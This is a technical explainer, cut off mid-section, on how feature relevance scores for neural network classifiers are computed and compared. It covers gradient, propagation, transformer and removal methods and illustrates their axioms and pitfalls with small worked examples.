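# Feature relevance scores for neural network classifiers and their reliability across models

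## What does a feature relevance score measure?

A feature relevance score measures how much one input, or group of inputs, contributes to a machine-learning model's output. Researchers compute these scores mainly for neural networks and other models that are too complicated to interpret directly. A doctor may want to know which part of a scan led a network to report a disease. An engineer may want to check that an image classifier responds to the animal in a photograph and not to the grass behind it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, treat "attribution", "relevance" and "contribution" as synonyms. Applied papers mostly use "importance". *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes the task as assigning credit or blame to the input features for their impact on a prediction.

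### Classifiers, logits and reference inputs

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers describing a case, x = (x1, …, xd), and returns a score for each class. Each number is a feature, such as a blood pressure reading or the brightness of one pixel. The raw score for a class is its logit, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. Relevance scores are usually computed for the logit of one chosen class, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of scores for single predictions, follows this convention. With only two classes, one logit is enough. A logit of 0 gives each class a probability of one half, and a positive logit favours the first class.

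A neural network computes its logits from weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. The starting weights and the order of the data are random. A number called the seed fixes both, so two runs of the same code on the same data can end with different weights if their seeds differ. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a network with more degrees of freedom than it needs may compute the same function with two different sets of weights, and that training can arrive at either.

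A single feature is sometimes too small a unit to score. One pixel means little by itself, and a patient's pain ratings four and eight hours after an operation are nearly the same measurement taken twice. In these cases, researchers score a feature group, which is several features that they treat as one.

A contribution is a difference, so it needs something to be a difference from. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people assign blame to a cause by imagining its absence, and that a network needs an input to play the part of absence. This is the reference input, which many papers call the baseline. For images it is often a black picture. Other common choices are a vector of zeros, the average of the data, a random training example or a blurred copy of the image. Most methods then aim for scores that add up to the gap between the two outputs:

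score of x1 + … + score of xd = f(x) − f(x′),

where x′ is the reference input. The choice matters a good deal, as a tiny case from Sarpong and Commey makes plain. Take f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Measured from (0, 0), neither feature achieves anything without the other, and two standard methods give each a score of one half. Measured from (1, 0), only x2 has changed, so x2 receives 1 and x1 receives 0. The model and the input are the same in both cases, and neither answer contains an error.

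### Signs, single inputs and averages

A signed score is positive if the feature raised the logit of the chosen class relative to the reference, and negative if the feature lowered it. An unsigned score gives only the size of the effect. Some methods produce only unsigned scores because they take absolute values. Ancona and colleagues left one such method out of their comparison because it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

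A local score concerns one input, while a global score summarises many. Local scores suit images, because the same pixel may show sky in one photograph and a dog's ear in the next. For tables of patient data, where a column means the same thing in every row, people usually want a global ranking, which they often get by averaging absolute local scores. *Modeling predictors of incomplete antenatal care utilization among reproductive-age women in Ethiopia*, for instance, ranks wealth, education and region by their mean absolute SHAP values. SHAP is a popular score that averages a feature's contribution over many subsets of the other features. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative scores from cancelling out. If a feature raises the logit by 2 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its signed average is 0, though it affects every prediction. However, a ranking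 by absolute values doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the logit.

Other global scores measure how much a model's prediction error grows when a feature's values are scrambled, and are computed without local scores. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews these methods. They require the true labels, which a score for a logit does not. The two kinds of score can disagree because a feature may change the logit a lot without improving the predictions.

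Part of the literature uses "local" and "global" in a second sense. Ancona and colleagues call a score local if it describes the effect of an infinitesimally small change to the input, and global if it describes the effect of a feature relative to a baseline, still for one input. They illustrate the difference with a linear forecast of capital from two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. Another dollar adds almost ten times as much to the forecast if it goes into the second investment, so a local score is the one needed to decide where to put new money. The first investment accounts for $105,000 of the $115,000 total, and explaining that total requires a global score.

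### Three questions for one number

Suppose blood pressure receives a high score in a model that predicts a disease. A reader may take this to mean that the model's output depends on blood pressure, that in the data blood pressure carries information about the disease, or that blood pressure causes the disease. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

Whether a model's output depends on a feature is a fact about the software. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats an algorithm's inputs as the causes of its output, and distinguishes a feature's value in a real object from the value someone enters into the program. An investigator can change the entered value freely, hold the other inputs fixed and record the output, without knowing anything about the outside world. If no such change ever alters the output, the model does not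 depend on the feature, and on this reading the feature's score should be zero.

The information a feature carries about the label is a property of the data, defined without reference to any model. Ewald and colleagues distinguish features that help predict the label on their own from features that still help once all the others are known. Neither property implies the other. If two fair coins are flipped and the label is 1 when exactly one shows heads, each coin alone is useless for predicting the label, but together they determine it. If the label equals x1, and x2 is x1 plus a little noise, then x2 is informative alone but adds nothing once x1 is known. Ewald and colleagues warn that no importance score gives insight into more than one of these associations at a time.

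A model can depend on a feature that carries no information about the label. In a counterexample from the same guide, x2 is an exact copy of x1, the label is independent of both, and the model outputs x1 − x2, which is 0 for every record in the data. Scrambling x1 alone raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3, so x1 gets a positive importance score.

A feature can also get a nonzero score when the model doesn't use it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model without body mass index to predict five-year mortality in 25,535 people from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. One version of SHAP gives body mass index a score of zero. Another version, which fills in unknown features with values that are likely given the known ones, gives it a nonzero score because it correlates with features the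 model uses.

Janzing and colleagues think the second result is a mistake. In their example, the model is f = x1 and x2 is an exact copy of x1. They regard any non-zero score for x2 as a flaw in the method, since f ignores x2. Chen and colleagues answer that whether it is a mistake depends on what one wants to know. People refused a loan need an explanation of the bank's model. In a test on peer-to-peer loan data, resetting features to their average in the order of the first version's ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than following the second's. A biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a drug is not interested in any particular model for its own sake. When Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, the second version recovered more of the 40.

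This seems the right way to settle the dispute, with one reservation about the genes. Chen and colleagues built the simulated response as a sum of the 40 genes' activity plus noise, which guaranteed that the genes were causes and that the response could not act back on them. Real measurements come with no such guarantee, and that is where the causal question begins. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, define a feature's causal effect as the difference in the average label between setting the feature high and setting it low:

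E[Y | do(Xi = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xi = −1)].

Here "do" means that someone sets the feature to the value rather than observing it. They then simulated small systems with known causal effects, which showed that SHAP scores can differ from those effects. A feature that the label causes, as a disease causes a symptom, gets a high SHAP score from a predictive model but has no causal effect on the label. In a chain where X1 affects X2 and X2 affects the label, X1 gets a low score because it adds no information about the label once the model has X2, even though manipulating X1 would change the label substantially.

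The notation is easy to confuse because Janzing and colleagues and *FADO* use the same symbols for different things. Janzing and colleagues use "do" for setting a number that enters a program and Y for the program's output, while *FADO* uses them for setting a quantity in the world and for the label itself. *CAS* (2026) writes the two targets as f(x) − f_base, the model's prediction minus a reference prediction, and E[Y(a1) − Y(a0) | X = x], the expected change in the outcome between two interventions, which does not involve the model. According to Parr, Wilson and Hamrick (2020), in *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance*, practitioners routinely read importance in a fitted model as a feature's own effect on the outcome, including in business and medicine.

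### Two models that agree on all their data

A pair of very small classifiers is enough to show how the first two questions separate when there is more than one model. Let the data have two features, x1 and x2, that are exact copies of each other, with mean 0 and variance 1. One can picture two thermometers that have always shown the same reading. The models are

- model A, with logit 3·x1
- model B, with logit 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2.

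Since x1 = x2 in every record, B's logit is also 3·x1. When both features equal 2, for example, both models give a logit of 6, a probability of about 0.998. The two models make the same predictions on every record, so accuracy on this data can't distinguish them. Any other pair of weights that sums to 3 does equally well. This is a simple case of a Rashomon set, the set of all models in a class whose loss is close to the best. Factors other than fit to the data, such as the seed or a penalty on large weights, determine which of these models a training run produces. Chen and colleagues describe a similar split among common regression methods. Lasso tends to pick a few features out of a correlated set, as A does, while Elastic Net spreads the weight over them, as B does.

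If x2 changes to 0 and x1 stays at 2, Model A still outputs 6, but Model B's output drops to 3. By this test of changing one input and holding the rest fixed, only Model B depends on x2.

But the altered input (2, 0) never occurs in the data. In the inputs that do occur, x1 and x2 always change together, and A and B respond identically. For example, changing both features to 0 takes both logits from 6 to 0. Whether A and B "use the same features" therefore depends on which inputs are considered. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent when their outputs are equal for all inputs. By that standard, A and B are different functions that coincide on the line x1 = x2. Someone who cares only about records like those already collected may find the standard too strict, but someone who expects one of the thermometers to break will not, because a broken thermometer produces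 the kind of input on which the models' outputs differ.

x2 carries exactly the same information about the label as x1, regardless of the model. We cannot tell from the data or the weights whether x1, x2, both or neither causes the label. The scores for A and B depend on the method, mainly on how it handles inputs like (2, 0).

### Claims about several models

Published claims that several models rely on the same feature usually come from comparing relevance scores. Researchers score the features in each model separately, then either apply a threshold to the scores or rank the features and perhaps keep only the top k. If the resulting lists overlap enough, they conclude that the models share the feature. Testing that conclusion requires a definition of a shared feature. A feature is shared if the output of every named model depends on it under a stated ablation, which means replacing the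 feature's value and recording how the output changes. If the ablation sets one feature to 0 and leaves the other at 2, models A and B share x1 but not x2.

*Explainable machine learning with wavelet‐enhanced multi‐scale texture analysis*, a study of heel-pad ultrasound in diabetes, trained seven classifiers on the same eight features and counted how many classifiers ranked each feature in their top five. The kind of score behind the ranking depended on the classifier. Some rankings used absolute coefficients, others used measures of how decision trees split the data, and one used the effect of scrambling a feature's values.

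*Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* ranks features by SHAP in ten kinds of model and compares the whole rankings pair by pair. The rank correlations range from 0.75 to 0.98, where 1 means identical order, and early pain ratings are at the top in almost every model. The paper goes from a finding about ten models to a claim about patients when it concludes that these predictors are "robust clinical signals rather than artifacts" of one method. Several of the top features came from the same pain ratings.

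Some papers conclude less from an overlap in top predictors. *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning*, on judging whether thyroid nodules are malignant, reports that three models had the same six predictors at the top, and calls the agreement descriptive. *Development of an interpretable machine-learning model to predict insufficient functional improvement*, on aquatic therapy after stroke, notes that correlated predictors can swap ranks or split the credit, and interprets its SHAP scores only for whole domains of predictors.

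## How do gradient and propagation methods compute relevance?

Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, works backwards from the output and computes how much each weight affects it. It can continue past the first layer of weights to the input features. Gradient and propagation methods use backpropagation, or a modified version of it, to score features. Most of these methods need little computation, since one backward pass scores every feature, even for an image with a million pixels.

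### The gradient at one input

The plain gradient scores a feature by the partial derivative of the logit:

score of xi = ∂f(x)/∂xi.

A gradient method scores feature xi by the derivative of the logit, which is the rate at which the logit changes when xi moves slightly and the other features stay fixed. Model A, with logit 3·x1, gets the scores (3, 0) at every input, and model B, with logit 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2, gets (1.5, 1.5). For images, researchers draw the derivatives as a heatmap called a saliency map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observe in *SmoothGrad* that these maps roughly follow the object in the picture but are full of scattered bright pixels.

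A rate is not yet a contribution. Multiplying it by the feature's value gives the method called gradient times input:

score of xi = xi · ∂f(x)/∂xi.

In a linear model, this product is exactly what the feature adds to the logit. At x1 = x2 = 2, the products are (6, 0) for A and (3, 3) for B, and each pair adds up to the logit of 6. For images, the multiplication also makes the map look sharper, but some of that sharpness comes from the image itself. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black-white edge in the input can produce an edge in the map even if the gradients have none.

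Both methods fail where the function has levelled off. Many networks are built from units that apply ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0. Sundararajan and colleagues show the problem with a single such unit:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

If a network's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1, the gradient at x = 2 is 0, and so is gradient times input, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. This problem is called saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives an example in which the output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs equal 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so removing features one at a time also fails to detect their contribution.

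Gradients can also jump, which can make relevance scores change sharply when the output barely changes. For example, a unit might output 0 until x reaches 10 and x − 10 after that. Gradient times input gives x a score of 0 when x is just below 10. When x is just above 10, it gives x a score slightly above 10 and the constant a score of −10.

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that jumps of this sort cause much of the noise in saliency maps. They moved in small steps from one photograph to a copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

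score of xi = (1/n) · Σk ∂f(x + εk)/∂xi,

where each εk is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They got the clearest maps with σ at 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because there was no correct map to compare them with. Their results therefore show that the maps look more coherent, which is a weaker claim than that they describe the network better.

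Sarpong and Commey show that the average equals the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at x is the original model's average output over the noisy copies. This no longer holds if one takes absolute values before averaging. Adding noise does little about saturation. In the example above, with σ = 0.5, only about 2.3 percent of the noisy copies of x = 2 fall below 1, where the gradient is 1, so the score is about 0.02. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that some noisy copies also fall outside the range of valid inputs and add further noise to the map.

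### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid saturation by collecting gradients along the whole straight line from a reference input x′ to the input x. Their method is called integrated gradients:

score of xi = (xi − xi′) · ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

In practice, a program computes the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the line, averages the results and multiplies the average by xi − xi′. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5 percent of the integral, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. The scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), and if they don't, m is too small.

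In the saturation example, the points on the line from 0 to 2 are 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

Each model's gradient is constant, so averaging does not change it. From the reference (0, 0) to the input (2, 2), integrated gradients gives relevance scores of (6, 0) for model A and (3, 3) for model B.

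The scores differ even though the two models give the same logit at every point on that line, where x1 = x2. This is because a partial derivative measures how the logit changes when x1 changes and x2 stays fixed. Even when the path stays inside the data, the derivatives along it describe small steps out of the data.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the logit and divides it up among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the input. *Playing the network backward* (2026) gives the basic rule for a ReLU network. Each unit passes its relevance down in proportion to what each of its inputs contributed:

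Ri = Σj (ai·wij / zj) · Rj.

Here ai is the value of unit i in the lower layer, wij is the weight from i to j, and zj is unit j's total input before ReLU, including a constant called the bias. Programs usually add a small number ε to zj to avoid dividing by a number close to 0.

Consider a network with two hidden units and no biases:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), f = 2·h1 + h2.

At the input (2, 1), h1 is 3, h2 is 1 and the logit is 7. The rule then works as follows.

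1. The logit of 7 consists of 6 from h1 and 1 from h2, so these are the relevances of the two hidden units.
2. The value of h1 consists of 2 from x1 and 1 from x2. So x1 receives two thirds of the 6, which is 4, and x2 receives 2.
3. The value of h2 consists of 2 from x1 and −1 from x2. So x1 receives 2 and x2 receives −1.
4. Adding these up gives x1 a score of 6 and x2 a score of 1, which together make 7.

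The gradient at this input is (3, 1), so gradient times input also gives (6, 1). Shrikumar and colleagues cite two earlier proofs that the original LRP rules, apart from adjustments for numerical stability, are equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor. The basic rule therefore has the same problem with saturation. At x = 2 in the earlier example, the hidden unit is at 0 and the whole output of 1 comes from the bias, so the bias receives all the relevance and x receives 0. This rule doesn't get around flat regions by using a baseline, although Sundararajan and colleagues write that LRP does. Other rules do differ from gradient times input, such as the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. Many users also apply different rules at different layers, so the name "LRP" alone doesn't identify a specific method.

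DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces derivatives with finite differences. It runs the network on a reference input and on the actual input, and records how much each unit's value changes between the two. In a linear layer, each input contributes its weight times its change. At a ReLU, the Rescale rule replaces the derivative with a multiplier, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. To score a feature, DeepLIFT multiplies the weights and multipliers along each path from the feature to the output, adds up these products over all paths, and multiplies the sum by the change in the feature.

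In the saturation example, moving x from 0 to 2 takes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 1/2. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, and x gets a score of 2 · 1/2 = 1. The jump at 10 also disappears, because DeepLIFT gives x a score only slightly above 0 when x is just above 10.

| Method | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | Model A at (2, 2) | Model B at (2, 2) |
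|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | (3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | about 0.02 | (3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Gradient times input | 0 | (6, 0) | (3, 3) |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | (6, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Integrated gradients from 0 | 1 | (6, 0) | (3, 3) |
| DeepLIFT from 0, Rescale rule | 1 | (6, 0) | (3, 3) |

Two older methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, discard negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass. The resulting pictures are sharp but can miss features that lower the logit. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a small network whose output falls as x2 rises, yet both methods give x2 a score of 0 for every input. Guided backpropagation also produces similar pictures for a trained network and a copy with random weights.

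### Grad-CAM

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that shows where in the image its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM scores positions in these grids, usually those of the last convolutional layer, instead of pixels. It first computes a weight for each feature map Ak by averaging the gradient of the logit over all Z positions in the grid:

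αk = (1/Z) · Σij ∂f/∂Akij.

It then adds the maps together with these weights and removes negative values:

score of position (i, j) = ReLU(Σk αk·Akij).

Suppose Grad-CAM combines two feature maps with two positions each, (4, 0) and (0, 2), using weights of 0.5 and −1. The weighted sum is (2, −2), and setting negative values to zero gives a final map of (2, 0). The second position therefore appears irrelevant, even though it counted against the class. Grad-CAM then enlarges the map to the size of the image, which is why its heatmaps look like soft blobs. The scores do not add up to the logit.

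Averaging the gradient can also hide positions that affect the logit. For example, if the gradient for one feature map is +1 at one position and −1 at another, the average is 0 and the map gets no weight. A later variant, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies the activation at each position by the gradient there. Models A and B have no grid, so Grad-CAM does not apply to them.

### Versions for transformers

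Language models and many recent image models are transformers, which represent their input as a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. A transformer updates each token with a weighted average of information from the others. The weights in this average are called attention weights and are given by A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d). The network computes the matrices Q and K from the tokens, d is the length of the vectors in Q and K, and softmax makes each token's weights positive and sum to 1.

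Attention weights may be unreliable as relevance scores, since Sarpong and Commey cite work in which quite different attention weights gave nearly the same predictions. Attention rollout combines the weights of all layers by multiplying the matrices (A + I)/2, where A contains a layer's attention weights and I represents the direct connection that carries each token past the attention step. This product does not include the logit, so rollout gives the same scores for every class.

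*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early attempt to apply LRP to transformers, scored whole attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, but did not trace relevance back to the input. That is harder because, according to *Playing the network backward*, the attention weights depend on the input, as do the mean and variance used to normalise each token. Under the ordinary rules, the total relevance therefore changes from layer to layer.

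One solution is to treat the attention weights and the normalisation statistics as constants. Suppose a unit takes 75 percent of a value of 4 from one token and 25 percent of a value of 8 from another. Its output is 3 + 2 = 5, and the tokens receive relevance in the ratio 3 to 2. Conservative propagation (2022) and DAVE (2026) both use this approach. It leaves out part of the first token's effect, because changing that token would also change both percentages. AttnLRP (2024) also propagates relevance through the softmax and the product QKᵀ.

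Later work has mostly filled gaps in LRP. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, not in the feed-forward blocks between them. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found that existing versions also lost part of the relevance because they ignored positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's place in the sequence. They treat each input as a token-position pair and give rules for several kinds of encoding. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the record of elementary operations that software already keeps for computing gradients, so LRP no longer needs separate rules for each network design.

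*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes transformer LRP in one backward pass, as the input times a modified gradient, and averages the absolute scores over many inputs to get a global score. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score tokens while a model is running. *LIG* (2026) adapts integrated gradients to transformers by applying the method layer by layer.

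Most of this work aims to keep total relevance constant from layer to layer. Checking that the total stays constant can catch errors in the calculation, but it doesn't show whether each token gets the right share. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) deals with disagreements between LRP scores and the effect of leaving out one part of the input at a time.

### What the axioms guarantee

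No one knows the correct scores for a real network, so Sundararajan and colleagues proposed judging methods by properties that any reasonable score should have, which they call axioms.

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT satisfy completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the change in the output, f(x) − f(x′). Completeness does not determine how to divide that total among the features. For model A at (2, 2), the scores (0, 6) would satisfy completeness as well as (6, 0) does, although A ignores x2.

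The scores depend on the choice of path. In the earlier example f = x1·x2, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) splits the score evenly between the features. A path that first raises x1 to 1 and then raises x2 gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1, since the product stays at 0 until x2 starts to increase. Both sets of scores are complete, so completeness alone does not determine which path to use. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features equally, which is a good reason to prefer it.

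Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the input and the reference differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The saturation example shows that the plain gradient fails this test. Second, any feature the function does not depend on must get a score of 0.

A feature with a score of 0 can still affect the output. For f = min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x1 the full score of 1 and x2 a score of 0, because x1 is the smaller feature all along the straight line from the reference to the input. Yet setting x2 to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also gives all the credit to the smaller feature, and Shrikumar and colleagues designed a second rule, RevealCancel, for such cases. Shapley values average each feature's effect over the orders in which features can change, and they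 give each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these two answers somewhat subjective.

Implementation invariance requires two networks to get the same scores if they compute the same function for all inputs. Gradients depend only on the function, so integrated gradients satisfies this. DeepLIFT does not, as one can check on a pair of networks from Sundararajan and colleagues:

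- f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)).

The functions f and g are equal everywhere. At (3, 1), with reference (0, 0), both output 1, and integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for f but (2, −1) for g, because the networks subtract the 1 at different points. This contradicts a table in Sarpong and Commey's survey that lists the Rescale rule as implementation-invariant. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives different scores for the two networks, but this depends on the LRP rule used. The basic rule above gives (3, −1) for both.

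This axiom matters for comparing models because it rules out score differences that come only from how a network is built. However, it applies only to networks that produce the same output for every possible input. Models A and B do not, so a method can score them differently without violating the axiom. The same is usually true of two training runs that reach the same accuracy.

### How the reference input changes the answer

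Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both use the difference between a feature's value and its reference value as a factor in the feature's score, so the score is 0 when the two values are equal. Suppose a hospital scores a patient's features against the average patient. If this patient's blood pressure is exactly average, its score is 0 even in a model that relies on almost nothing else. The score measures how much a feature contributes to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average patient's, and an average blood pressure contributes nothing.

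When the reference is a black image, black pixels get zero relevance. Gradient times input has the same problem because it implicitly uses zero as its reference. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly detects a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, the map can never highlight the ball.

For the two small models, moving the reference for integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) halves every score. From (2, 0), only x2 changes on the way to (2, 2), and A gets (0, 0) while B gets (0, 3). A reader who saw only this result might conclude that A uses neither feature. Anyone comparing scores between models needs to use the same reference for all of them and should report it.

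Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they used an all-black image, which matches the background. For DNA sequences, they either used the expected frequencies of the four letters or averaged the results over several shuffled copies of the sequence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference whose output is close to 0, so that the relevance scores account for nearly the whole output. They add that the reference should also contain no signal, like a black image or pure noise. An output near 0 doesn't guarantee this, because someone can alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that the network's output for "elephant" is 0.

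Expected gradients avoids relying on a single reference by drawing many from the training data and averaging the integrated gradients over them. A black pixel can then get a nonzero score, since most of the references are not black at that point. The method therefore compares the input with typical data instead of a blank image. Sarpong and Commey also describe a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred copy of the image and sharpens it step by step, to avoid the unnatural images on a straight line from black to the input.

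### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested whether two images that look the same and get the same label also get similar relevance maps. They took 512 images that a trained network classified correctly from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and scored the pixels with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Then they randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8. For all three methods, on average, fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps changed much less, so the high scores mostly moved between nearby pixels.

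Deliberate changes altered the maps far more. Ghorbani and colleagues adjusted the pixels over 300 small steps, each chosen to make the map less like the original. They kept the total change to each pixel within a limit and the predicted label the same. In one case, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the maps from all three methods highlighted a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to attack.

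They trace the effect to curvature. In a linear model, such as A or B, the gradient is the same for every input, so changing the input cannot alter it. In a deep network the gradient varies with the input, and tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in its direction. In networks with more than one layer, the input direction that most alters the map can differ from the one that most alters the prediction, so an attacker can change one without changing the other.

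Ghorbani and colleagues attributed the fragility to the network rather than to the saliency methods. On their account, the network's sensitivity differs between two images that look identical to a person. A saliency map measures sensitivity at one input, so the maps may be right about both images. This seems correct for the plain gradient, which is defined at a single point. But an explanation that applies to one photograph and not to an indistinguishable copy is of little use to someone who wants to know why the network recognised the truck.

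Later papers confirmed and extended the result. Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider it well documented that an attacker can produce almost any map with a negligible effect on the prediction. They list stability among the properties a score might be required to have. A score is stable if, for some fixed number L, the scores of two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between the inputs. The plain gradient of a ReLU network cannot meet this condition in general, because it jumps wherever a unit switches on or off.

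## How do removal methods score a feature or a group of features?

Removal methods take a feature away from a model, run the model again and record what changes. They don't need gradients or access to the weights, so the same code works on a neural network, a set of decision trees or a model that a company offers only through a web page. But they need more computing time, because each removal takes at least one extra run of the model.

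Most classifiers accept only complete inputs, so removing a feature usually means replacing its value. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe 26 published methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it combines the effects of different removals into a score. The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues made more than 60 new methods by combining them in new ways.

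### Removal, output and combination

The simplest replacement comes from a reference input, such as zeros or a blurred copy of the image, though large smooth objects such as mountains survive blurring. Many methods instead average the model's output over replacement values from the data. Marginal removal draws these values without regard to the features that remain, while conditional removal draws them from what the remaining features make likely. If xS stands for the values of the features that remain, the two averages are

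- marginal: F(xS) = E[f(xS, Xrest)]
- conditional: F(xS) = E[f(X) | XS = xS].

Suppose both thermometers in the running example read 2, and a method removes x1. Marginal removal replaces it with x1 readings from all records, which average 0. Conditional removal can only replace it with 2, because x1 is 2 in every record where x2 is 2. Training a new model without the feature also removes it, but takes more computation.

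A removal method may score features by their effect on the logit for one input, the loss for one input, or the average loss over a dataset. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the true label, so a feature that strongly raises the logit for a wrong class gets a large positive score based on that logit and a negative score based on the loss.

v(S) denotes the watched quantity when the model has only the features in the set S. If that quantity is a loss, v is its negative, so that a higher value is better. With d features there are 2^d such sets, which is usually too many values to read, so a combination rule reduces them to one number per feature. The simplest rule scores feature xi as v(all features) − v(all features except xi).

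### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion replaces a feature, or a patch of pixels, with a fixed value and records the drop in the logit. At (2, 2), replacing x1 with 0 lowers model A's logit from 6 to 0, and replacing x2 does not change it, so the scores are (6, 0). Replacing either feature lowers model B's logit by 3, so its scores are (3, 3). If we used conditional removal instead of zeros, every score would be 0, because the missing reading can be inferred from the remaining thermometer.

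Permutation importance is the global score that measures how much the loss grows when one column of the data is shuffled across records. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as a ratio that they call model reliance:

model reliance = expected loss with the feature shuffled / expected loss with the original data.

A value of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means shuffling the feature doubles the loss. The ratio can fall below 1 if, for example, the model's prediction rises with the feature when the outcome actually falls. Fisher and colleagues also compute the range of this ratio over all accurate models of a given class.

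We can apply the idea to A and B without labels by recording the mean squared change in the logit. Shuffling x1 replaces a reading x with a reading x′ from another record, which changes A's logit by 3·(x − x′). Two independent readings with variance 1 have a mean squared difference of 2, so x1 scores 9 · 2 = 18 in model A, while x2 scores 0. In model B each weight is 1.5, so each feature scores 2.25 · 2 = 4.5. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) derives the same expression, twice the squared weight times the variance, for the expected rise in squared error of a linear regression fitted by least squares.

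These numbers are the right ones for judging how much worse a fitted model's output would get if one thermometer started reporting readings from the wrong day. Model A's output would get much worse if x1 failed and no worse if x2 did. Model B's output would get moderately worse if either one failed.

Leaving a feature out and retraining, often called LOCO ("leave one covariate out"), gives quite different results. Without x2, training finds a model with logit 3·x1, which predicts exactly as well as the original, so x2 scores 0, and x1 scores 0 for the same reason. The scores are (0, 0) whether the original model was A or B, because the calculation uses the original weights only to measure the original loss.

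A zero is the correct score for a hospital that wants to save money by removing one of two identical instruments, but the two zeros don't mean that temperature is useless and that both can go. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, describe this as a general failing of the method: two perfectly correlated features look unimportant even if they carry a lot of information. They also retrained models on several thousand random subsets of features and checked whether a subset's total score predicted the retrained model's performance. The problem was severe for handwritten digits, where many features overlap and a pixel's neighbours nearly always make up for its absence, with a correlation of −0.45 for LOCO scores and 0.49 for permutation importance.

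### LIME

LIME removes many random sets of features from one input, runs the model on each altered input, and fits a linear model to the results. The coefficients are the scores. More exactly, LIME chooses numbers b0, b1, …, bd to minimise

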